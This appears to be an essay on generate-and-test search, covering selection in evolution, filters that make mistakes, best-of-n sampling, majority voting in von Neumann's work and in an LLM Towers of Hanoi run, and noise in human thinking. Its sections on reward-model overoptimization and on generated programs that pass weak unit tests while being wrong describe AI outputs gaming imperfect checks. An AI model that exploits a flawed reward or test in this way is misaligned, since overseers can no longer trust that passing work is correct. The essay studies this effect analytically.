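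The Japanese geneticist Motoo Kimura used Haldane's cost of selection in 1968 to argue that most changes in DNA must spread by chance, because no population could sustain selection for so many. *Selection As Noisy Channel* goes too far in treating his conclusion as forced by the limit on how much information selection can transmit. John Maynard Smith and others pointed out that selection can act on many genes together if the individuals that fail to reproduce are mostly those carrying many unfavourable variants. Each change then requires fewer reproductive failures than Haldane's calculation suggests.

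Chance also limits what selection can do, because some individuals leave more offspring through luck alone. As a rule of thumb, an advantage much smaller than 1/N has little effect on whether a variant spreads in a population of N breeding individuals. A variant that improves reproduction by one part in 10,000 would spread or disappear mostly by luck in a population of 1,000. In a population of a million, once the variant had become common enough, selection would usually decide its fate.

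Hledík, Barton and Tkačik derived a more general limit in *Accumulation and Maintenance of Information in Evolution* (2022). They measure the information that selection has accumulated as the KL divergence between the distribution of gene frequencies that populations reach under selection and the distribution they would reach without it. This information can't grow faster than the population size multiplied by the cost of selection, measured either by the shortfall in reproduction or by how much reproductive success varies. The limit holds for any pattern of mutation and selection in the standard models they consider. Mutation keeps eroding the information, so selection must keep maintaining it, and maintaining a bit takes less selection when it is spread thinly over many genes.

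### Biased mutation

Evolution's results also depend on which mutations occur. When useful mutations are rare, the first one to arrive often spreads before a better one appears. The rate at which a mutation arises and then takes over is roughly proportional to its mutation rate times its advantage. If mutation A arises four times as often as mutation B but has only half the advantage, A will take over first about two times in three. In a very large population, both may be present from the start, so B will usually win.

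Cano and colleagues tested this in *Mutation Bias Shapes the Spectrum of Adaptive Substitutions* (2022). They collected genetic changes that had helped yeast, the gut bacterium *E. coli* and the bacterium that causes tuberculosis adapt. In all three, how often a type of mutation appeared among these changes was nearly proportional to how often it arose in the first place. The filter let through only beneficial changes, but the proposals strongly influenced which beneficial changes the organisms ended up with.

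The way genes produce structures can also introduce bias. In *Symmetry and Simplicity Spontaneously Emerge from the Algorithmic Nature of Evolution* (2022), Johnston and colleagues ask why so many protein clusters are symmetric. A symmetric structure needs fewer separate instructions because it can reuse them, so many more genetic sequences produce it. Random mutation therefore finds simple structures far more often than complicated ones, and simple structures can become common even where they are no fitter. Symmetry can also be useful, in which case selection and mutation favour the same structures.

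These findings bear on an old dispute about whether natural selection is creative. Hugo de Vries and some other early geneticists saw selection as a sieve, which could only remove what mutation had already produced. Stephen Jay Gould thought that Darwin's theory required selection to be creative, and that selection could be creative only if variation was plentiful, came in small steps and had no preferred direction. The evidence on biased mutation suggests that variation often does have a preferred direction, so some of the direction of evolution comes from the proposals, which here are mutations.

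The philosophers Elliott Sober and Karen Neander disagreed about what selection explains. Sober held that it explains why a population contains the kinds of individuals it does, but not why any particular individual has its traits, which come from inheritance and mutation. Neander replied that cumulative selection changes which new variants are likely to arise. Her point holds at least for the clicking lock. A burglar who has kept 7-7-3 will try 7-7-3-1 next with a probability of 1 in 20 instead of 1 in 160,000, because the clicks made him keep the first three numbers.

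## What happens when the filter makes mistakes?

The burglar could build on 7-7-3 because the lock never clicked at a wrong number. Suppose each wrong number had a 1 in 20 chance of clicking too. A burglar who kept the first number that clicked at each step would be right only about half the time, and would get all four numbers right about once in 14 attempts.

Unit tests, the short automatic checks that programmers run on their code, miss some bugs, and recruiters sometimes hire the wrong person. When a filter makes mistakes like these, generating more proposals may not improve the result and can even make it worse.

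### The odds after testing

Let a be the probability that the filter accepts a right candidate and b the probability that it accepts a wrong one. With a hit rate of p, a draw is both right and accepted with probability p × a, and both wrong and accepted with probability (1 − p) × b. Dividing the first by the second gives the odds that an accepted candidate is right:

odds after testing = p/(1 − p) × a/b

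The first factor is the odds before testing, and the second is the filter's likelihood ratio. *Odds Law* (2026) builds its theory on this result and points out that a single test can't multiply the odds by more than its likelihood ratio, however the candidates were generated. The number of draws doesn't appear in the formula.

Suppose one candidate in a million is right, and the filter accepts every right candidate and 1 in 1,000 wrong ones. After a billion draws, it will have accepted about 1,000 right candidates and a million wrong ones. Only about 1 in 1,000 accepted candidates is right, and that proportion would be the same after a trillion draws. Hitting the target takes about 20 bits, but this filter can supply at most 10, because it is only 1,000 times as likely to accept a right candidate as a wrong one.

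*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) analyses a system with a fixed number of draws that picks at random among the accepted candidates and fails if there are none. Its chance of success is the chance that the filter accepts anything, multiplied by the share of accepted candidates that are right. In the example, that gives:

| Draws | Success with a perfect filter | Success with a likelihood ratio of 1,000 |
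|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,500 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,600 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 63% | 1 in 1,000 |

With few draws, the imperfect filter does almost as well as a perfect one, because the draws probably don't include a wrong candidate that it would accept. By 10,000 draws, drawing more candidates no longer improves the results. Someone who tested the search with only a few draws could easily mistake the filter for a perfect one.

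Rejecting right candidates does less harm than accepting wrong ones. Suppose a stricter version of the filter rejects 90 per cent of the right candidates but accepts only 1 in 100,000 wrong ones. Its likelihood ratio is 10,000, so about one accepted candidate in 100 is right. However, it accepts a candidate only about once in 100,000 draws, instead of once in 1,000. Using a stricter filter and making more draws can therefore increase precision, but only if the filter separates right from wrong better when it is strict.

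### A second test

Testing the accepted candidates again can also raise the likelihood ratio. If the second test is as good as the first and its mistakes are independent, the two ratios multiply to a million, and a candidate that passes both tests is as likely to be right as wrong. For every right candidate that passes the first test, about 1,000 wrong ones pass too, and about one of those passes the second. After a third such test, about 99.9 per cent of the remaining candidates would be right.

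A second test doesn't help if it misses the same errors as the first. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, describe a program that was supposed to pick out the positive numbers in a list. It wrongly turned fractions into whole numbers, but passed its tests because they contained only whole numbers. Adding more tests with only whole numbers would not have caught the error.

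Adding more tests also helps less when the tests share some blind spots. Suppose that a tenth of the wrong candidates that pass the first test would pass every test of that type. One wrong candidate in 10,000 then gets through however many tests are run, so the combined likelihood ratio cannot exceed 10,000. In the example, at most about one accepted candidate in 100 would be right. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* warns that repeated checks of one candidate by the same verifier are not independent, so asking a language model ten times whether an answer is correct gives much less evidence than ten independent tests.

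### Programs that pass their tests

Stroebl and colleagues measured how this limit affects language models that write programs. They used two collections of programming problems, HumanEval and MBPP, with the original unit tests as the filter. They counted a program as correct only if it also passed the many additional tests in later versions of the collections. The models wrote at least 200 programs for each HumanEval problem and 50 for each MBPP problem.

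The less accurate a model was on a single try, the larger the share of its passing programs that were wrong. For several models, even the programs that passed were right less often than the first try of GPT-4o, then a leading model from OpenAI. So those models couldn't have matched GPT-4o's first-try accuracy, however many tries they were given.

Stroebl and colleagues suspect that weaker models write fragile programs because they understand the problems less well. They may be right, but the odds formula predicts much of the pattern without that assumption. Suppose the tests accept every right program and 1 in 10 wrong ones. If a weak model is right 30 per cent of the time, about 81 per cent of its passing programs are right. A strong model that is right 90 per cent of the time does better on its first try without any tests.

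A wrong program that passes its tests can also be worse than no program. In a second experiment, a correct program scored 1 point, a wrong one that passed lost points, and finding no passing program scored zero. When a wrong program lost 4 points, submitting one was worthwhile only if it was at least 80 per cent likely to be correct. All four models tested did best with five tries or fewer, even though extra tries carried no penalty of their own, and the best number was zero when the penalty for a wrong program was high enough.

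Later tries did worse because problems differ in difficulty. Each try is independent, so on a single problem with a known hit rate, a program that passes on the 5,000th try is as likely to be right as one that passes on the first. But the models solved the easy problems within a few tries, so the later passes came mostly from hard problems, where the hit rate was low and a pass was more likely to be a mistake. The effect was strong in Llama-3.1-70B and much weaker in the Code Llama models, and Stroebl and colleagues found no intuitive reason for the difference.

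*Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) found the same effect in mathematics. If a model is nearly always wrong on a problem, the chance that a passing answer is wrong is roughly the filter's false-acceptance rate divided by the share of answers that pass. With a false-acceptance rate of 1 in 1,000 and one pass in 500 tries, that chance is about one half. When human experts rechecked accepted answers, they found more mistakes among those that had taken many tries. Language models that rechecked the answers underestimated the number of mistakes.

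A filter's mistakes do more damage when the candidates it accepts shape the next proposals. A burglar who mistakes a false click for the first number of a lock's combination will try only combinations that begin with that number, and none of them will work. *NOVA* (2026), a theoretical study of AI systems that search for new knowledge, describes a similar problem in which the system keeps some wrong results, learns from them and then produces more like them. Anchoring the proposals to a fixed baseline limits how far they drift, but it doesn't remove the wrong results the system has already kept.

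### Picking the highest score

When a filter ranks candidates, its mistakes show up as a winner that is worse than its score suggests. Suppose that scores and true values both follow a normal distribution, are measured in standard deviations from the average, and have a correlation of r. The true value of a candidate is then

true value = r × score + a remainder

The remainder is independent of the score, so it averages zero even for the candidate with the highest score. The winner's expected true value is therefore r times the expected highest score. The highest of 1,000 scores averages 3.2 standard deviations, which is also the average true value of the winner under a perfect ranking. With r = 0.5, the winner's true value averages only 1.6 standard deviations, the same as under a perfect ranking of 12 draws.

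In this model more draws always help, though slowly. Errors of a different shape can reverse that. Imagine a recruiter whose test measures ability perfectly for 9,999 applicants in 10,000. The remaining one has seen the answers and gets the top score whatever their ability. If the recruiter hires the highest scorer, the average ability of the person hired is as follows, in standard deviations above the average applicant:

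| Applicants | Perfect test | Correlation of 0.5 | Perfect except for rare cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 0.8 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 1.6 | 2.9 |
| 10,000 | 3.9 | 1.9 | 1.4 |
| 100,000 | 4.4 | 2.2 | 0.0 |

The test with rare cheats is excellent for a small search, and its results are best with around 1,000 applicants. Adding more applicants makes the result worse, because they are more likely to include a cheat than someone much better than the best honest applicant so far. With more than about 7,000 applicants, the recruiter would do better with the other test, even though it is far less accurate about nearly everyone. With 100,000, the person hired is almost certainly a cheat.

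This is a crude case of *heavy-tailed* errors, in which very large errors are much more common than in a normal distribution. If errors are normal, a very high score usually comes from a good candidate with a moderate error in its favor, because two moderate deviations are more likely than one enormous one. With heavy-tailed errors, one enormous error may be the more likely explanation, in which case the candidate is probably ordinary.

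*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) describes best-of-n as a competition between the highest-scoring right answers and the highest-scoring wrong ones. Wrong answers can win even when all scores are normally distributed, if their scores vary more. Suppose right answers average 1 point with a standard deviation of 1, and wrong answers average 0 with a standard deviation of 2. A wrong answer is then nearly 5,000 times as likely as a right one to score above 6, so a search that keeps drawing until it finds such scores will return mostly wrong answers. The paper also proposes a way to use the scores alone to estimate the risk of drawing too many candidates.

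### Over-optimizing a learned reward

The best-known measurements of this decline come from an OpenAI paper, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). It studied reward models, which are networks trained to predict which of two answers people would prefer. Because human judgements are expensive, Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion weights in place of people and treated its scores as the true value. Smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion weights, learned from its judgements. The researchers then used the small models as filters and the large model to score the answers they selected.

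As the number of draws grew, the true value first rose and then fell. For best-of-n, this formula fitted the results well:

gain in true value = d × (α − βd)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence from the original proposals, and α and β are constants that depend on the filter. The gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance, where the KL divergence is four times as large. If the peak came at 100 draws, for example, the gain would not return to zero until about 5 million. Gao and colleagues chose the formula from results with up to 1,000 draws and then confirmed it with up to 60,000. Larger reward models held up better under selection, while those trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance.

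Normally distributed errors can't produce this decline. Selection raises both the true value and the error, in proportion to their variances. With r = 0.5, the error has three times the variance of the true value, so a quarter of the winner's apparent advantage is real, and this real advantage keeps growing with more draws. Gao and colleagues think the decline comes mostly from answers unlike those the reward model was trained on. For instance, if longer answers were usually better in training, the model may keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping. Their experiment also leaves out the errors that arise when people's judgements don't match what they want.

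How much selection can improve the answers depends on how much the filter has learned. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) analyses a filter that has learned from M comparisons between pairs of answers. The comparisons cover at most 2M answers, and in the paper's simplified model the filter has no information about any others. The gain therefore can't exceed the gain from picking the best of those 2M answers. For normally distributed values, this limit grows only as the square root of log M. The number of draws sets a second limit of the same form, and the lower of the two applies. Doubling the comparisons therefore justifies about twice as many draws, and going beyond that risks over-optimizing.

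Aouad and colleagues tested this by treating a reward model with 70 billion weights as the ground truth. They trained smaller filters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and drew up to 8,192 answers per question. For the smallest filter, the square root of log M accounted for 99.2 per cent of the variation in the best gain, compared with 99.0 per cent for log M and 57.1 per cent for M. The experiment is therefore clear evidence that the gain grows slowly with more data, but weaker evidence that it follows the square root of log M.

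Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, look for the best number of draws. Leaving out constants and logarithms, they prove that best-of-n falls short of the ideal answer by at most about

C/n + ε√n

For a simple target, C is 1 divided by the hit rate, so the first term measures the risk that the draws don't include a good enough candidate. The second term depends on ε, the typical size of the filter's errors on ordinary proposals. If best-of-n makes the candidates with the largest errors n times as likely, the average squared error can grow by a factor of n, and the typical error by a factor of √n. The first term shrinks with more draws and the second grows, so an intermediate n is best. Cutting the filter's errors to an eighth of their size makes the best n about four times as large.

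The formula gives only an upper limit on the loss, but Huang and colleagues also construct cases in which the loss does grow with √n. They propose a more cautious method that sets a threshold from the scores and accepts a candidate with a probability that rises the further its score is above the threshold. The top-scoring candidate is more likely to be chosen than the others but not certain to be, and drawing more candidates can't push the result below a guaranteed level.

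Huang and colleagues compared best-of-n with the cautious method on GSM8K, using Phi-3-Mini, a small language model, and 8,192 draws per problem. With the smallest of four reward models, best-of-n lowered accuracy by 5.6 per cent relative to a single draw. The cautious method raised it by 0.9 per cent, which is within the margin of error, even with its caution set to the value that worked best. With the largest reward model, best-of-n raised accuracy by 13.1 per cent and the cautious method by 12.4. Many of the differences between the methods were not statistically significant. On these problems, improving the filter helped much more than using a poor filter cautiously.

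### What better proposals save

The filter's likelihood ratio has to be about 1 divided by the hit rate for half of the accepted candidates to be right. If one candidate in a million is right, the filter can accept only about one in a million of the wrong ones. Even with such a filter, the search needs about a million draws to find a right candidate.

Raising the hit rate to 1 in 1,000 cuts both the number of draws and the filter discrimination needed by a factor of 1,000. A right candidate now turns up about once in 1,000 draws, and a candidate that passes the original filter, with its likelihood ratio of 1,000, has even odds of being right. Making the filter 1,000 times more discriminating would have improved those odds as much, but the search would still have needed as many draws as before. The number of draws determines how rare a candidate the search can find, and the filter's discrimination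 determines what fraction of the candidates it keeps is right.

*Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion for sampling methods in general: how far a method falls short depends jointly on the coverage of the proposals and on how well the filter accepts right answers without also accepting wrong ones. Huang and colleagues prove that the proposals limit every selection method, even with unlimited compute. In the worst case, the unavoidable loss is proportional to ε√C, where ε is the filter's error and C is inversely proportional to the hit rate. A hundredfold higher hit rate therefore reduces the loss tenfold if the filter's errors stay the same.

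*Odds Law* assumes that the filter's mistakes don't depend on where the candidates come from, but a better source of proposals may also produce wrong candidates that are more likely to pass. If the hit rate rises from one in a million to one in 100,000 and the remaining wrong candidates pass the filter ten times as often, the odds that an accepted candidate is right hardly change. In the programming experiments, at least, a larger share of the programs that passed the tests were right when they came from stronger models.

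## Can a noisy mind hit a narrow target?

A person's judgement is also a filter, and it varies from one occasion to the next, as do their ideas, memories and movements. Whether this noise keeps them from hitting a narrow target depends mostly on where in the search it occurs.

Noise can enter a generate-and-test system when the system generates candidates, judges them, retains the survivors, or carries out its choice. For the burglar at the clicking lock, noise can affect which numbers he thinks of trying, or make him mishear a click, forget a number he has found, or press the wrong button.

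Noise in the candidates usually does the least harm. Suppose 90 per cent of someone's ideas about a problem become pure noise and the rest are as good as before. At worst, the hit rate falls to a tenth of what it was, so finding a right answer takes at most ten times as many ideas on average. The filter then has to provide up to 3.3 more bits of selection, but someone who always recognises a right answer still ends up with one. If their judgement is less reliable, the extra wrong ideas give them more chances to make a mistake, and the filter needs a higher likelihood ratio to make up for the lower hit rate.

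Noise in judgement limits how good the chosen candidate is, but judging each candidate several times and averaging the scores can reduce that noise. When scores had a correlation of 0.5 with true value, the best of 1,000 candidates averaged 1.6 standard deviations above an ordinary one. If the errors are pure noise, averaging nine scores per candidate raises the correlation to 0.87 and the winner's average to 2.8. Using the same 9,000 judgements to score 9,000 candidates once each would raise the winner's average only to 1.9. Averaging does not remove a bias that affects all nine scores.

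### A million steps in a row

A perfect plan can still fail in execution. Suppose a plan has a million steps, all of which have to be right, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of going wrong. The chance of finishing without an error is 0.999^1,000,000, or about 1 in 10⁴³⁴. Halving the error rate would raise that only to about 1 in 10²¹⁷.

Now suppose five people work out each step independently, and the group does whatever at least three of them agree on. The group can go wrong only if three or more people make a mistake on the same step. There are ten ways to pick three people out of five, so the chance of this is about 10 × (1/1,000)³, or 1 in 100 million. Over a million steps, the chance of failure is about 1 per cent.

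| Tries per step | Chance of a wrong majority at one step | Chance of a million right steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in 10⁴³⁴ |
| 3 | 3 in a million | 5% |
| 5 | 1 in 100 million | 99.0% |
| 7 | 3.5 in 100 billion | 99.997% |

Longer tasks need only a few more tries per step. With seven tries, the group would have a 97 per cent chance of getting every step right in a billion-step task.

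These figures assume that the tries go wrong independently. Suppose instead that 1 per cent of the errors are shared by all five people, perhaps because their instructions contain the same misprint. A million steps will then contain about ten shared errors on average. The chance of success drops from 99 per cent to about 1 in 22,000, and adding more people with the same instructions won't raise it.

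Majority voting can also fail because of a few unusually hard steps. Suppose ten of the million steps are so confusing that each person has a 60 per cent chance of giving the same wrong answer. This hardly changes the average error rate, but a majority of five will be wrong 68 per cent of the time at each of those steps. The group gets all ten right only about once in 100,000 attempts, and adding voters would make the wrong answer even more likely to win.

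### Reliable machines from unreliable parts

In his 1952 lectures, *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components* (published in 1956), the mathematician John von Neumann asked how a machine could work reliably if its parts sometimes failed. The simpler of his two methods is much like the one above. Three copies of a machine do the same calculation, and a component called a majority organ outputs whatever at least two of them agree on.

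The majority organ can fail as well. If it fails with probability ε, and each copy is independently wrong with probability η, the result is wrong with probability

ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³)

Here 3η² − 2η³ is the chance that at least two of the three copies are wrong. If a machine applies this correction repeatedly, using organs that fail 8 per cent of the time, the error settles at roughly 10 per cent. But if the organs fail more than one time in six, each correction moves the error closer to 50 per cent, until the output is no better than a coin toss.

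In this design the final output comes from a single component, so the machine can't be more reliable than that component. Von Neumann avoided this limit by replacing each wire with a bundle of wires. A bundle means "yes" if at least 93 per cent of its wires are active and "no" if at most 7 per cent are. After every operation, extra components combine the wires in small groups, which moves a bundle that has drifted towards the middle back towards "yes" or "no". With components that fail one time in 200, he calculated that bundles of 1,000 wires would fail in about 3 per cent of operations, and bundles of 10,000 in only a few out of ten billion.

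The scheme also needs the errors to be independent. Von Neumann shuffled the wires between operations because a machine with feedback might otherwise keep repeating its mistakes. He admitted that it was unrealistic to assume neurons fail independently and at a constant rate.

For the human nervous system, von Neumann assumed 10¹³ working parts, each active ten times a second, and one serious error in 10,000 years. This would require bundles of about 28,000 lines. He thought such numbers were possible with parts as small as neurons, but doubted that the brain followed such a rigid plan. In *Reliable Systems Using Unreliable Units*, the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch wrote that von Neumann was unhappy with his results because they required better neurons than he could expect in real brains.

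In *The Stability of Biological Systems*, McCulloch recalls that von Neumann also asked how he could drink three glasses of whiskey, enough to change the thresholds of his neurons, and still think, speak and walk. Voting does not explain this well, because alcohol affects the whole brain at once and may push all the voters in the same direction.

### A million moves without a mistake

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) tried voting with language models on the Towers of Hanoi puzzle. The player must move a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. In earlier tests, leading models that tried to write out the whole solution usually succeeded with up to five or six disks and almost always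 failed with more.

Meyerson and colleagues' system, MAKER, prompts a model for one move at a time. Each request contains the rules, a strategy that determines the right move, the previous move and the current position. The model answers with its move and the new position, and MAKER repeats the request until one answer is three votes ahead of every other. It then includes the winning position in the next request. MAKER discards answers that are badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens, because these are often signs that the model's reasoning has gone wrong.

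If a single vote is right with probability p, and there is only one wrong answer to compete with, the right answer wins with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

where k is the lead required. With an error rate of 1 in 1,000, a lead of two votes would give about a 35 per cent chance of solving the whole puzzle, and a lead of three about 99.9 per cent. The lead of three takes only slightly more than three votes per move on average, since the first three votes nearly always agree.

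The researchers ran MAKER with GPT-4.1-mini, a small model from OpenAI, and the system made every move correctly. The run also showed that errors were not fully independent. In an earlier test, the researchers had given the model the same 10,000 steps twice and found none that it got wrong both times. But a sample of that size can easily miss a problem that affects one step in 100,000. If errors were independent, the first two votes in the full run should both have been wrong on no more than one or two steps. The actual number was much higher when the researchers accepted long answers and repaired badly formatted ones, and it fell when they discarded such answers.

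One move took 18 votes to decide. In two of the wrong answers that Meyerson and colleagues reproduce, the model read a stack from the wrong end and mistook disk 14 for the top disk, which was disk 2. Both answers made the same illegal move but described the new position differently. MAKER therefore counted them as different answers, which split the wrong votes, and the right answer eventually won.

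Small steps matter as much as voting. If MAKER voted on whole blocks of moves, a vote would be right only if every move in the block was right. Meyerson and colleagues' formula implies that, with an error rate of 1 in 1,000 moves, voting on blocks of 5,000 moves would cost about 150 times as much as voting on single moves.

The experiment is good evidence that a noisy system can carry out a very long plan, but the researchers supplied the strategy to test execution alone. A short program could have made the same moves. In a preliminary experiment on multiplication, models also voted on how to split up each problem. With enough votes, accuracy reached 100 per cent for pairs of five-digit numbers and about 95 per cent for six-digit pairs. But multiplication splits into small parts with definite answers, and many problems may not.

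### Keeping what the search has found

Noise can also destroy a good candidate after the filter has accepted it. Von Neumann gives the example of a memory that stores a single yes or no and flips to the opposite with probability ε in each cycle. If it starts out right, its chance of being right after s cycles is

½ + ½(1 − 2ε)ˢ

If the memory has a 1 in 1,000 chance of flipping each cycle, it is right 57 per cent of the time after 1,000 cycles and practically 50 per cent of the time after 5,000. The computer scientist Peter Gács (1986) notes more generally that information stored in an unreliable computer decays, so the computer has to maintain it actively.

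In evolution, selection maintains genetic information by removing bad copies. In 1971 the chemist Manfred Eigen worked out how long a sequence could be before copying errors overwhelmed selection. In the simplest version of his model, the best sequence makes σ times as many copies of itself as any other sequence does. If it has L letters and each has a probability u of changing during copying, a copy is perfect with probability (1 − u)ᴸ. Leaving aside the rare mutations that turn another sequence back into the best one, it survives only if

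σ × (1 − u)ᴸ > 1

This means that L has to be less than about (ln σ)/u, a limit known as the *error threshold*.

Suppose the best sequence makes ten times as many copies as its rivals, and copying changes one letter in 1,000. Selection can then maintain a sequence of up to about 2,300 letters. If the sequence has 1,000 letters, about 30 per cent of the population carries the best version, and at 2,000 letters only 4 per cent does. At 3,000 letters the best version disappears, even though it still makes ten times as many copies as its rivals.

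Reducing copying errors raises the limit on sequence length more than strengthening the filter does. If the best sequence made 20 times as many copies as the others instead of ten, the limit would rise only from 2,300 to 3,000 letters, whereas halving the error rate would double it to 4,600. The threshold is this sharp only because the model treats all the other sequences as equally bad. But it is similarly hard to make up for a bad memory with good judgement, and one advantage of writing an idea down is that the person doesn't have to keep finding it again.

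### How noisy is human thinking?

People often give different answers to the same question (reviewed in Sanborn, Zhu and colleagues, 2025, *Noise in Cognition*). When people choose between two gambles with similar expected values and later see the same pair again, they change their choice about 25 per cent of the time. Part of this comes from a gradual shift towards less risky gambles, but one analysis that allowed for this shift still found inconsistency in more than 14 per cent of repeated choices.

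Sanborn and colleagues argue that most of this noise arises in the mental computation itself, rather than in the senses or in slips in responding, which psychologists have often blamed. Their main evidence is an experiment by Drugowitsch and colleagues, in which people combined several visual cues to decide which category the cues indicated. The experimenters repeated some trials exactly, so they could separate random errors from consistent mistakes in reasoning. They attributed two-thirds of the variability in this task to random errors in the inference.

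Human noise is also correlated over time. When people try to tap a key every three seconds, a thousand times in a row, most changes between taps are small, but very large ones are more common than a normal distribution would predict. Their errors also drift, and each one is related to others long before it. Asking one person the same question five times in a row may therefore give much less information than five independent votes.

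Sanborn and colleagues think this pattern arises because the brain explores hypotheses by sampling. In the kind of algorithm they describe, a thinker starts with one hypothesis and considers a small random change to it. The thinker always adopts the new hypothesis if it is more probable, and adopts it half the time if it is half as probable. In the long run, the thinker spends time on each hypothesis in proportion to its probability. This is a form of generate-and-test with deliberate noise in both the proposals and the filter.

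The final decision can be reliable even if the filter is noisy. Suppose one explanation is 90 per cent probable and another 10 per cent. Someone who acts on a single sample will choose the less probable one a tenth of the time, but taking the majority of nine independent samples reduces this to less than once in 1,000 times. A real thinker would need more than nine samples, because neighbouring samples in this kind of search resemble each other.

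A version of the algorithm that runs several linked searches at once reproduces many features of the timing errors, including their long-range drift. Sampling is therefore a plausible source of the noise, but the evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that the noise arises in the computation. Sanborn and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet applied their model to the perceptual tasks that revealed the noise. They also accept that noise is harmful in activities such as driving, and that the best surgeons and athletes stand out partly because they have less of it.

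Wang and Wilson (2026), in *Separating random and deterministic sources of computational noise in explore-exploit decisions*, tried to measure how much of the variability in people's choices is random. Their 65 participants saw four payouts from a pair of slot machines and then chose which machine to play. The experimenters repeated each game several minutes later with the same four payouts, without telling the participants. Someone with a consistent quirk in how they read the payouts should choose the same machine both times, whereas random noise should often lead to different choices. Wang and Wilson estimated that consistent reactions to the payouts explained 14 per cent of the variability (95 per cent interval 5 to 29 per cent), leaving up to 86 per cent for random sources.

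The 86 per cent is an upper limit because it includes everything that changed between the two games, such as where participants were looking or what they remembered from earlier games. Some of those causes may not be random. In tests on simulated choices, the method also underestimated the consistent part by about a third. Correcting for this would raise that part's share of the variability to roughly a quarter.

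Participants' choices varied more when they had six choices ahead of them instead of one, and so had more to gain from exploring. The random and consistent parts of this variability grew in about the same proportion. Wang and Wilson suggest that people may have given less weight to the payouts in the longer games, since halving that weight has much the same effect on choices as doubling the noise. An increase in apparent randomness may therefore come from a looser filter.

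In *The One Thing Our Brains Rely on to Generate New Ideas*, the neuroscientist Kevin Mitchell (2023) argues that noise helps generate the candidates. He thinks that past learning suggests a few options, random neural activity adds variety, and the person then evaluates the options and picks one. When familiar approaches stop working, part of the brainstem releases noradrenaline, which makes networks of neurons noisier so that they can settle into new patterns.

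If the evaluation is reliable, this arrangement can produce precise results from very noisy ideas. But the experiment with visual cues suggests that evaluation can be quite noisy too. The role of noradrenaline may also be less simple than Mitchell suggests. In *The effect of atomoxetine on random and directed exploration in humans*, experimenters gave people a drug that slows the removal of noradrenaline in the brain. People's choices became noisier when they had more choices ahead, but the increase was smaller in those who took the drug than in those who took a placebo.

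### From noisy to imprecise, and back

The same person can change a quarter of their choices between gambles with similar expected values and still choose fairly reliably when one gamble is clearly better. When the expected values are similar, the choice makes little difference on average. Sanborn and colleagues also report experiments with a clearly better option, such as a 15 per cent chance of £30 and a 10 per cent chance of £10, compared with a 15 per cent chance of £10 and a 10 per cent chance of £30. With pairs like this, people contradicted themselves only 2.4 per cent of the time in one experiment and 5.5 per cent in another.

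A procedure without noise can still miss a narrow target. One that always enters 0-0-0-0 is perfectly consistent, but it opens the lock only if that happens to be the code. A tape measure missing its first centimetre gives the same wrong length every time, so measuring again with it won't reveal the mistake. Random errors can be easier to deal with because they tend to cancel out when measurements are averaged, and they show up as disagreement between measurements.

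The damage from noise depends on when someone can check for errors. Take the million-step task again, with an error rate of 1 in 1,000 and a check that never makes a mistake. Whenever the check finds an error, the person goes back to the last point that passed and tries again.

| When the check takes place | Average number of steps carried out |
|---|---|
| Only at the end | more than 10⁴⁴⁰ |
| After every 1,000 steps | 2.7 million |
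| After every step | 1.001 million |

The check at the end detects success as reliably as the checks after each step, but it is useless in practice because the whole sequence almost never succeeds. The checks after each step can miss up to about one error in 100,000 and still keep the chance of success at 99 per cent. False alarms matter much less, because they only make the person repeat a correct step.

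The person also has to be able to discard bad attempts. A writer can produce 20 bad drafts of a letter and send only the good one. A surgeon can rehearse an operation but can't undo a wrong cut. Physical skill sets a similar limit. If a player's darts scatter around the point of aim with a standard deviation of 3 centimetres in each direction, they will hit a circle 1 centimetre in radius only about 5 per cent of the time, even when the player aims at its centre. A player with one dart will probably miss, while one who can keep throwing will hit the circle after 18 or 19 throws on average.

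People seem to plan in ways that make such limits easier to cope with. Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues (2026) report in *Looking deeper into the algorithms underlying human planning* that people drop unpromising lines of thought early and split large tasks into smaller ones. In a fast game where participants had to trace a rewarding path through moving disks, they looked less far ahead or updated their plans less often, but kept their calculations precise. Looking less far ahead is sensible when a person can plan again after the next few steps.

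A filter doesn't help when the first action is final. If the push-button lock jammed after one wrong combination, the burglar could still tell whether it had opened, but too late to try another combination. His chance of success would be the hit rate of a single draw, or 1 in 160,000 if he guessed at random.

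## Where are the goals of a system that samples and selects?

A system that has to act on a single draw has nothing to choose between, so its behaviour shows which candidates it tends to propose but not which ones its filter prefers. With more draws, the behaviour depends on both the proposals and the filter, and an observer who wants to know the system's goals has to separate their effects.

Suppose a system repeatedly chooses between two options. Each draw proposes A with a probability of 90 per cent and B with 10 per cent, and the filter always prefers B. The system chooses B if at least one of its n draws proposes it, so

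probability of choosing B = 1 − 0.9ⁿ

The system chooses B 10 per cent of the time with one draw, 52 per cent with seven and 90 per cent with 22. An observer who sees the one-draw system choose A nine times out of ten would probably say that it wants A, although its filter always ranks B above A.

Watching for longer wouldn't correct this mistake. Another system could propose B 31.6 per cent of the time, make two draws and prefer A. It would choose B only if both draws were B, which also happens 10 per cent of the time. The two systems' choices would look the same even though their preferences are opposite.

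### Separating proposals from preferences

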